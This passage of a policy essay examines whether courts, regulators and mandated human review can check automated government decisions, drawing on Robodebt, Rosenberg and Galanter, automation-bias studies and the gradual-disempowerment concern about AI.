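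The federal memoranda would not have helped the people who sued Idaho, Arkansas or Michigan either, because the memoranda bind federal agencies and those systems belonged to states. The federal government helps pay for Medicaid and the administration of unemployment insurance, so it could attach conditions to the money. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to consider doing this with their grants but did not require it.

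A claimant usually can't enforce the rules herself either. By its own terms, M-24-18 created no rights for the public, and normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If the office never uses its right to inspect the software, the supplier has no reason to complain.

The largest gap in government purchasing rules is that they don't apply to private companies. Lenders, employers and landlords can buy AI on whatever terms they like. A supplier that builds good logs and a fair override for a federal agency might sell the same version to everyone, because maintaining two is expensive. But the supplier can still build a screen that makes agreeing with the AI quicker than disagreeing if a private lender wants one.

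## The case against quiet venues: weak enforcement and insider advantage

Sceptics think most victories in quiet venues achieve little, just as a contract clause that nobody enforces does little for a benefit claimant. Their main arguments, that enforcement is weak and that insiders have the advantage, are much older than the debate about AI.

### Courts without a budget

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg (2023), in *The Hollow Hope*, first published in 1991, argues that American courts can rarely produce significant social reform by themselves. He gives three reasons:

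1. Courts can enforce only rights that existing law arguably contains, so lawyers have to fit a broad grievance into a narrower claim.
2. Judges are less independent than they look. Politicians appoint them and can rewrite the statutes they apply, and judges seldom stay far from the elected branches for long.
3. Courts can't carry out their own decisions. They depend on officials who may dislike the ruling and who control the money and staff.

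All three apply to the benefits office. A claimant who objects to software judging her case may have to argue about the wording of a letter instead. If she wins, the legislature can authorise the software. If it doesn't, the officials who bought the software will carry out the judgment.

Rosenberg thinks courts can sometimes overcome these constraints. They need earlier rulings that support the claim, substantial support in Congress and the executive, and some public support, or at least little opposition. They also need one of four things: rewards for complying, penalties for refusing, a market that can deliver the change without officials, or administrators who want to comply and can use the court order as cover or to demand resources.

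His best-known example is school segregation. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that separate public schools for Black and white children were unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about 1.2% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the government withhold federal money from segregated schools, and in 1965 it made much more money available. By 1972–73, that share was about 91%. According to a review of the book in Chronicles, the share in Mississippi rose from 0.02% in 1963–65 to 91.5% by 1971.

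The timing supports Rosenberg, but not completely. Across the South, the share was still about a third in 1968–69. It rose to about 86% within two years, after the Supreme Court told school boards to stop delaying. By then judges had a federal statute and federal money behind them, so it is hard to say how much either the courts or Congress would have achieved alone.

*Enforcing Desegregation* (2024) objects more directly, crediting a federal trial court with a decisive role in ending the racial caste system in Macon County, Alabama. But the court overcame some of its constraints by adding the US Department of Justice to the case, and Rosenberg says courts need that kind of help from the executive. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes* (University of Chicago Press), Rosenberg complains that many critics have misread him as saying courts are irrelevant, though he still maintains that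 *Brown* contributed "little or nothing" to civil rights.

Court rulings on automated decisions meet some of Rosenberg's conditions better than rulings on segregation did. Few voters will oppose a ruling against a risk score, and an overworked benefits manager may welcome an order that makes the ministry pay for more caseworkers. But if hardly anyone cares about the issue, few politicians will spend effort or money enforcing the ruling.

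### Settling the cases you would lose

Rosenberg mostly discusses what happens after a court victory. The law professor Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), explains why some victories never happen. He distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. A repeat player can learn from each case and adjust its strategy. It also gets to know the judges and clerks, as *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) explains. Most importantly, it can give up money in one case to protect a rule that matters in hundreds of others.

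Suppose an agency faces 100 appeals over its scoring software and expects to lose 30 of them. It pays those 30 claimants in full, at $2,000 each, for a total of $60,000. It fights the other 70 and wins 65. The rulings would show the agency winning 93% of the time, because the claimants with the best arguments settled before a ruling. Settling was sensible for each of them, since they would have gained nothing extra from a precedent that protected thousands of strangers. The agency had more reason to avoid that precedent, which could have cost it millions.

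According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, a large body of research supports the view that repeat players are relatively successful. But *A Classic at 25* (1999) argues that nobody has yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" clearly come out ahead there. Win rates can't easily resolve this because, if Galanter is right, many of the most informative cases never reach a judgment.

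People who rarely go to court can partly overcome this disadvantage by acting together. A legal aid office or a union can become a repeat player too, and it can look for a client who will refuse a settlement.

### Quiet issues and organised business

Galanter's argument is about courts. For agencies and legislatures, sceptics cite *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), in which the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on corporate takeovers. These rules matter a great deal to company managers but interest almost no one else. Culpepper found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted. He attributes this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, and thinks campaign donations matter much less.

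These advantages shrink when the public starts to care. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull technical subject until the collapse of the energy company Enron made it a scandal. Culpepper's book also covers executive pay, where managers faced an angry public.

If Culpepper is right, moving a neglected issue to a quiet venue may give opponents an advantage. A claimants' association that raises automated decisions with an agency will face suppliers who employ specialists, know the officials and have time to comment on every draft. California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions after businesses objected. Large companies have similar advantages on standards committees.

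The argument is weaker for courts, because a judge has to hear both sides and a lobbyist can't discuss the case with her in private. Low salience also isn't permanent. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a later collection of studies, concludes that salience is socially constructed and not simply determined by the policy area. Outsiders can therefore try to raise it, though they would then no longer be acting quietly.

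### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia's federal government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It didn't need AI, because its central calculation was simple enough to do on paper. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, explains that the Department of Human Services spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. It issued a debt to anyone who could not explain a discrepancy.

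This method, called income averaging, works for someone with a steady wage but can be badly wrong for anyone else. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost her job. For the second half she claimed a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and correctly reported no income. Averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, her averaged income would entitle her to only A$100 a fortnight. The department would demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

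The government had warnings before Robodebt began. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was a good reason to stop and check. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

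Beach found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,970 each. Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount, while the government had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in the legal question.

### More than 420 rulings

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn benefits decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that using income averaging to raise debts was unlawful, and he did so again four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the tribunal heard these appeals in its first tier, where hearings were private and decisions unpublished.

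The department did not appeal the rulings to the second tier, where the decision would have been public. It could therefore lose to one claimant and keep using averaging against everyone else. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that later investigated the scheme, found more than 420 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts based on averaging. Another 114 decisions accepted such debts, but the Commission found that these had not considered the relevant law.

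This went further than Galanter's pattern, in which the repeat player pays to avoid an unfavourable ruling. The department could receive hundreds of unfavourable rulings with little consequence because nobody outside could read them. Some officials didn't read them either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that a manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission it was impossible to read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

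Other quiet institutions failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017, and the Commission found that the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. It also found that the head of the Department of Human Services had stopped staff from answering an internal request for legal advice because of concern that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permitted. The department never had the advice finalised or acted on it.

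### What finally stopped it

Publicity alone did not stop Robodebt. Public criticism was "deafening" by early 2017, according to the official summary, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. The minister for human services responded partly by using the media against recipients who complained. He also made some improvements, including a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging, but the unlawful calculation stayed in place. Voters re-elected the government in May 2019, and the scheme continued.

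The decisive pressure came from the Federal Court, where a ruling would be public and much harder to ignore. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases there in 2019. In the first, the government received advice that the claimant had a "very good" chance of winning. As Galanter would have predicted, the department then recalculated her debt using her actual income instead of letting the case proceed (InDaily, *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt*, 2022).

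The second claimant was Deanna Amato. The department had demanded A$2,754 from her and taken A$1,709 from her tax refund. When it recalculated the debt, it found she owed A$1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*. It repaid the money, but this time the case continued, partly to decide whether it owed her interest.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded that averaging was an unlawful basis for these debts. On 19 November the government announced it was winding back the scheme, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. Six days later the government conceded the main points in Amato's case, including that raising the debt by averaging was unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid reported that the judge made orders both sides had agreed to, without a full hearing.

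The best explanation is that law stopped Robodebt, once the dispute reached a venue where the government could no longer contain the result. Publicity probably helped by bringing people to lawyers and keeping attention on the issue. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Shorten, a minister in the next government, quotes the Commission's finding that a senior official, Renée Leon, was the first to take steps to end the scheme. That suggests legal advice can work inside a department if someone in charge is willing to act on it.

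The lawsuit's success is some evidence against Rosenberg's argument, because it came against a newly re-elected government that had defended the scheme for years. But his argument concerns broad social reform, and Robodebt was fairly easy to end. One department ran it and could stop, whereas desegregation required thousands of school officials to do something new. A court may likewise find it much easier to stop a central scoring system than to make hundreds of offices hire caseworkers and read files again.

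### The inquiry and the settlements

The class action first settled for A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. A new government took office in 2022 and set up the Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

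The government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. The two settlements total about A$660 million. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the two settlements plus all the unlawful debts, so most of it is money the government was never entitled to.

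About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, fewer than a third of the number who had received unlawful debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that helped fund the litigation took a dispute over its own payout to the appeals court in August.

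The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments identify important tribunal rulings and show them to senior officials, and that the new tribunal publish them. It also told the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted nearly all of the recommendations, at least in principle. The scheme was gone, but in March 2026, more than six years after the court case, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decision-making.

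### Lawsuits that help even when they lose

Supporters of litigation reply that sceptics overlook its effects outside court rulings. In *Rights at Work* (1994), the political scientist Michael McCann studied the American campaign for pay equity, which sought equal pay for different jobs of equal value. Courts were mostly unsympathetic, but McCann found that lawsuits helped organisers recruit members, led workers to see low pay as a violation of their rights, and gave unions bargaining power. In Washington State, a public employees' union won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal two years later, but the state still agreed to raises worth about $100 million.

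McCann's evidence is a good reason not to judge a lawsuit only by its verdict, but it is a much weaker argument for acting quietly, because the lawsuits helped largely by attracting attention. The pay equity campaign also had unions that could organise workers between hearings. People rejected by the same software usually have no such organisation.

A court's findings can also become useful years later. In 2019 an English judge found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could have created false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over such shortfalls, and most of the convictions still stood when a television drama about them caused an outcry in January 2024. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once that May. Because the judgment had already established that the software was unreliable, politicians did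 not have to do so themselves when the drama gave them a reason to act.

Carney's rulings were also useful later. They changed almost nothing in 2017, but he published an article on the legal problem the next year, and the Royal Commission's report mentions him 118 times. Litigation can also give advocates a place in later negotiations over legislation, because the government has a reason to consult people who beat it in court. These benefits do little for people who have already paid false debts.

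### What would separate the two views for AI

Robodebt fits parts of both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. A better test would look at offices that nobody sued. When a court rules against one benefits office's use of AI, supporters should expect similar offices to change too, because government lawyers read rulings. Sceptics should expect little change unless politicians, money or a public campaign supports the ruling. Researchers could measure, before and after the judgment, how often caseworkers at each office overrule the software and how long they spend on a file.

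Researchers would also have to separate the effect of a ruling from the effect of its publicity. Comparing famous cases with obscure ones would be misleading because journalists tend to cover the worst abuses. But some rulings come out on days when an election or a natural disaster fills the news, so their coverage depends partly on luck. If those rulings change agencies as much as comparable rulings on slow news days, court victories can work without much attention. There may be too few rulings on AI to test this in one country yet, though Gules-Guctas collected 71 American case files, so large samples are possible.

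Testing Galanter's argument requires data on cases that never reach a judgment. An agency could report how many automated decisions it reverses after someone appeals, how many of those appeals end without a ruling, and whether it then changes the software for everyone else. If agencies routinely pay the claimants with the best cases and don't fix the software, published judgments will make AI decisions look more lawful than they are.

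## Do legal requirements for human review preserve human judgment?

When someone wins limits on automated decisions through a court, regulator or similar body, the remedy usually requires a person to take part. Michigan brought staff back into its fraud determinations, Medicare requires a health professional to review an insurer's refusal, and Canada requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company can usually avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by giving a person a meaningful role. These remedies all assume that the person can tell when the software is wrong and will act on that judgment.

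### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the best-known criticism of that assumption. It examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider other information.

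Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, but in most of the experiments Green cites, they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Requiring meaningful input doesn't solve this, because explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

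An agency often buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

Second, Green argues that oversight rules shield bad systems from criticism. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the detective. Austria's employment service praised its software as more objective than its staff, then called it only a second opinion when critics objected.

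This second argument is partly independent of the first. If reviewers caught most errors, the public would be right to take some comfort from human review. But even good review wouldn't address the objection that the police shouldn't use facial recognition at all.

### Officials who follow scores and officials who don't

Field evidence shows human reviewers failing in two opposite ways. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly depart from pretrial risk scores. According to the studies Green cites, they often detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

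Some of those detentions may be justified, because a judge can know things the tool leaves out, but the racial difference is harder to defend. The two failures need different remedies. Telling the London officers to be more sceptical might help, but telling the judges to override more often could make things worse.

Officials may also be selective about which advice they accept. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed the advice that matched their professional intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust. In experiments on evaluating schoolteachers, participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert, but they were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Such reviewers do exercise judgment, but they may correct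 the software mainly when it conflicts with their prejudices.

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They screen reports of abuse and neglect with the help of a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied their decisions when the score was wrong, and Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the errors. Having the report itself to consider, as well as the score, probably helped them.

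### Doctors and language models

Most of the recent experiments on reviewing AI advice involve doctors, so they are indirect evidence about a benefits office, though one might expect doctors to be unusually good reviewers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which experts did much worse when a simulated AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience helped, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

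*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given error-free advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

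If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group received good advice and no group worked without advice, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading physicians and how much came from their missing out on help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an older simulation with 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without advice, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

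Review has worked better in other trials. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). They usually caught these, and using the model under their supervision led to fewer errors overall. But many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The trial also didn't test the model alone, so it can't show how much the supervision added.

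*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, though notes might not reveal subtler influence.

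Several things seem to separate the good results from the bad ones. The cardiologists were reviewing work in their own field. In a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias. The doctors in the chatbot trial saw the patient themselves, so they had their own evidence to compare with the machine's. Checking also has to be practical, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as verification gets harder. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research that found time pressure can increase overreliance and having to answer to others reduces it.

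The benefits caseworker has almost none of these advantages. She may know the rules well, but she has a weekly target and doesn't open the file.

### A worked example: 10,000 decisions

Suppose software makes 10,000 benefits decisions, of which 500 are wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.) A caseworker reviews every decision. She corrects 100 of the wrong ones, but she also overturns 95 of the 9,500 correct ones. The office ends up with 495 errors, five fewer than without her review.

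She leaves 99% of the correct decisions alone, so she isn't especially careless. But there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so spoiling 1% of the correct ones cancels out fixing 19% of the wrong ones. She fixes 20%, so she corrects only slightly more errors than she introduces.

Her review becomes less useful as the software gets more accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong and she reviewed them in the same way, she would correct 20 errors but change 99 correct decisions to wrong ones, raising the total number of errors from 100 to 179.

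The original software could instead flag the 1,000 decisions in which it has the lowest confidence, which in this example include 300 of the 500 errors. The caseworker would review only those. If she previously spent six minutes on each case, she could now spend an hour on each without working any longer. The last column assumes that the extra time lets her catch 60% of the errors she reviews, but that she also becomes more willing to disagree with the software and wrongly changes 3% of the correct decisions.

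| | All 10,000 cases, six minutes each | 1,000 uncertain cases, same accuracy as before | 1,000 uncertain cases, an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions fixed | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 95 | 7 | 21 |
| Errors remaining | 495 | 447 | 341 |

Reviewing a tenth of the cases therefore removes many more errors than reviewing all of them. But the other 200 errors are among the 9,000 decisions that nobody reviews, so those 200 people would get the wrong result even if the reviewer were perfect. They may include the most unusual claimants. The Arkansas home care algorithm failed to account for diabetes problems, and software that ignores a condition can't flag a case as uncertain because of it.

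The approach also depends on how well the software identifies its own weak cases, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

The 9,000 unreviewed decisions could also count as solely automated under Article 22, while the first arrangement would look much safer to a lawyer because a person saw every case. An office that wanted to avoid lawsuits might therefore choose the arrangement with 495 errors over the one with 341.

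### Making review better

The last column of the table shows why reviewers need time, but they also need to be free to disagree. Green includes written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers should test. The written justifications that the benefits office required might prevent some of the 95 bad overrides in the example, but they could also discourage the 100 good ones. A fairer rule would have reviewers give a short reason whether or not they override.

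A more promising idea is to have the caseworker record a preliminary decision before she sees the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. She would have to open the file, but working this way takes about as long as deciding the claim unaided, so the office would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

Planted test cases would at least show whether review works, and *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a good precedent. In the 1970s, US government auditors began testing the Internal Revenue Service's telephone help line, then a new way for the tax agency to advise the public. An early audit found that about 87% of the line's answers were correct. The agency disliked the auditors' methods, so in 1988 it set up its own system of test calls, and it still measures the line's accuracy.

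A benefits office could likewise put files with known answers into the caseworkers' queue. It would need to include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, or a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It would also need many test files. The caseworker in the example wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, so 200 files with correct recommendations would reveal only about two such mistakes.

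Recording how often reviewers override the software takes much less work. A rate near zero is a good reason to investigate, and British and European guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that review is only a formality. But the caseworker in the example overrides 195 decisions, about 2%, and only just over half of those overrides are right. If her manager set a target of 5%, she could reach it by overturning another 305 decisions at random. Nearly all of those decisions would have been correct, so the total number of errors would rise to about 776.

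### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues would move much of the human effort from individual files to the system itself. They warn that review only at the final stage can create a "façade" of individual due process, because staff end up auditing a black box's output. Wisconsin and Nevada, for example, emphasise that a person reviews each AI recommendation on unemployment claims before the state issues a decision.

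Ho and colleagues start their legal argument from the *Mathews* test for due process, which considers the risk of a wrong decision. An agency that has never tested its AI can't say how high that risk is, so they conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. They admit that no existing law explicitly requires the full evaluation they want.

An agency would first measure how well its current staff perform. It would then run a small pilot of the AI-assisted process, compare its results with the staff's, and keep checking after launch. Riskier systems would need more demanding tests. Experienced staff would help design and test the software, audit random samples of its decisions, and handle appeals and difficult cases.

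The comparison with existing staff is the most useful part of the proposal, because human decisions can be very bad. In 2023, US agencies handled nearly half of their food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. Ho and colleagues therefore worry that requiring tests only for AI would protect bad manual systems. They prefer continued monitoring to long approval processes and would let agencies run limited pilots without the full set of tests.

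Green also wants evidence before an agency relies on human oversight, but would make adoption harder. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show that its reviewers can do their job, and get approval from the public or an elected body. This would be better at stopping systems that shouldn't exist. But public approval is a weak safeguard if hardly anyone attends the hearing, which is likely for an issue as obscure as benefits software.

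Evaluation is better suited to venues that get little public attention, and one court has already ordered something close to it. In a case about failures in Missouri's food assistance programme, which did not involve AI, a federal judge ordered the state to report average call waiting times and how many denials resulted from missed interviews. A judge could similarly order an agency to report both kinds of reviewer error. Purchasing offices could also require the tests in contracts, which Ho and colleagues consider perhaps the most promising route.

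### Fewer errors or continued control

People want human review both to reduce errors and to keep people in control, but a measure can do one without the other.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the details. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. One proposed explanation is that the physicians weren't skilled at prompting the model. But if accuracy on written cases were all that mattered, the trial would be an argument for leaving the physician out, and models have improved greatly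 since then.

Control is harder to define. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides it into "tracking", meaning that the system responds to people's reasons, and "tracing", meaning that someone who understood the system and could influence it is responsible for what it does. Suppose a ministry decides that nobody should lose benefits for missing a deadline while in hospital. Tracking would require the system to stop refusing benefits in those cases, and tracing would require an official who knew how the software treated missed deadlines and could have changed it. An official's signature does not provide either kind of control, as the termination letters for the humanities grants showed.

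Reviewing only uncertain cases reduces errors in the example, but it leaves 9,000 people's claims without human review. Utah's acne pilot, in which physicians check fewer prescriptions as the AI treats more patients, involves a similar tradeoff. Having caseworkers decide before they see the score does more to keep people in control. It would be worthwhile even if it never improved accuracy, because the office would keep staff who can decide claims themselves.

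Ho and colleagues try to serve both goals. They want agencies to measure dignity and public understanding as well as accuracy. They would also allow more automation wherever tests show that it beats unassisted staff, so people would still control the system but would no longer control many individual decisions. This could work well for years, but the experienced staff who check the software will eventually retire, and their replacements may never have decided an ordinary claim.

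The office could reduce this problem by having caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answer. At 30 minutes each, 500 claims a year would take only 250 hours. This would give the office an up-to-date measure of human accuracy and keep its staff in practice.

### Data that would settle it

How reliably people can spot a language model's hallucinations "remains an open question", according to *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) concluded that helping them do so is also difficult, based on two studies of people judging an AI system that was usually, but not always, right. Most of these experiments also last only an hour or two, while a benefits office loses its capacity for judgment over years.

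A better study would randomly assign real claims to four groups: software alone, staff alone, ordinary review of the software's decision, and review in which the caseworker decides first. Experts who didn't know which group a claim was in would work out the right answer. The researchers would count the errors that reviewers fixed and those they introduced, and check whether either kind was more common for particular types of claimant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, they would need roughly 6,700 claims in each group. A large agency could supply these fairly easily, although checking them all would be expensive.

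That would settle the question about errors. To learn about control, researchers would have to follow the offices for several years, testing how well staff decide claims unaided and how quickly their decisions reflect a change in policy. They could also switch the software off for a week to see whether the office can still do its work. If ordinary review reduced errors and staff kept their skills, Green would be too pessimistic. If errors fell but the office could no longer manage a week without the software, the review requirement would have improved decisions without stopping the delegation to the software.

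## Can case-by-case venues reach a harm that builds up across society?

A benefits office that preserves its caseworkers' judgment has solved its own problem, but the gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns how much human judgment remains across thousands of offices, banks and employers. That amount can fall a long way without anyone doing something a court would stop.

In a hypothetical country, people make all the important decisions today. Each year they hand 5% of the decisions they still make to software, so after fourteen years they make only about 49% (0.95^14). No one has a case in any single year, because each transfer may be lawful and useful, and no law sets a minimum share that people must keep.

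Winning some lawsuits would help less than one might expect. If courts stopped one in ten transfers of decisions away from people, people would still make only about 52% of the decisions after fourteen years. To keep that share at 70%, courts would have to stop half of all transfers. These figures count every decision equally, but a bail decision matters more than a parking permit, so well-chosen cases could protect more than the figures suggest.

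### Standing and the dismantled agency

To sue in a US federal court, someone must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. The humanities grants litigation shows how this requirement affects a claim about a whole institution.

In July 2025, long before ruling on who had cancelled the grants, McMahon let people sue over grants they had already won. One of them, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had lost $60,000 for a book about a temple theft, an economic injury. Scholarly associations could sue on behalf of members like her. But McMahon dismissed the claims about the "institutional dismantling" of the agency, which covered closed programmes, staff cuts and the effect on future funding. She found that the claimants lacked standing and that these issues were not for a court to decide.

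The dismissed claims most resemble gradual delegation. A refused claimant at the benefits office is in Kadetsky's position, while the loss of experienced caseworkers is like the staff cuts, which caused no injury the court would recognise. The NEH claimants had an advantage over anyone contesting gradual delegation, because the cuts they challenged were sudden and followed a presidential order. ACLS, an umbrella body for scholarly associations and one of the claimants, said it would appeal the standing ruling.

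Standing is a serious obstacle in American federal courts but a smaller one in some other places, as the SyRI case showed. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that four elderly Swiss women could not sue individually over their country's climate policy, but that their association could.

### A small share of a large harm

A claimant with standing still has to connect the defendant to the harm. If 5,000 organisations each contribute a little to a loss of human control, any one of them can argue that the result would be the same without its contribution.

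Climate lawsuits have partly overcome this defence. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that emissions from new American cars were too small a part of the problem to sue over. In 2019, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court did not accept that the country's share of emissions was too small to matter.

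Those judges could measure contributions to the harm because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and the Dutch courts could take their 25% target from international climate science and diplomacy. Delegation has no common unit or agreed target, so a judge who wanted to order a ministry to do its part would have to invent the number.

The remedy may also be inadequate when a court can bind only one company. If it orders a lender to have staff read every application, the lender's costs rise and its competitors can take its customers. OpenAI made a similar point when Florida asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. The company's spokesperson wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

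Companies that agree to slow down together take a different legal risk. A September 2026 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Courts can therefore be used to challenge collective restraint as well as to impose it.

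Even if every company is a defendant, judges may think they lack the power to order the remedy. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was injuring the young people who sued and that federal policy had contributed to it. It still dismissed their case because a plan to phase out fossil fuels would require many policy choices that belonged to Congress and the president.

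Timing makes all of this harder. In the fourteen-year example, a claimant in year two would be complaining about a loss that was only predicted. By year fourteen the loss would be obvious, but the experienced staff would have left and the deadline for challenging most of the individual steps would have passed. In England, for example, a claim for judicial review must normally start within three months.

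### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

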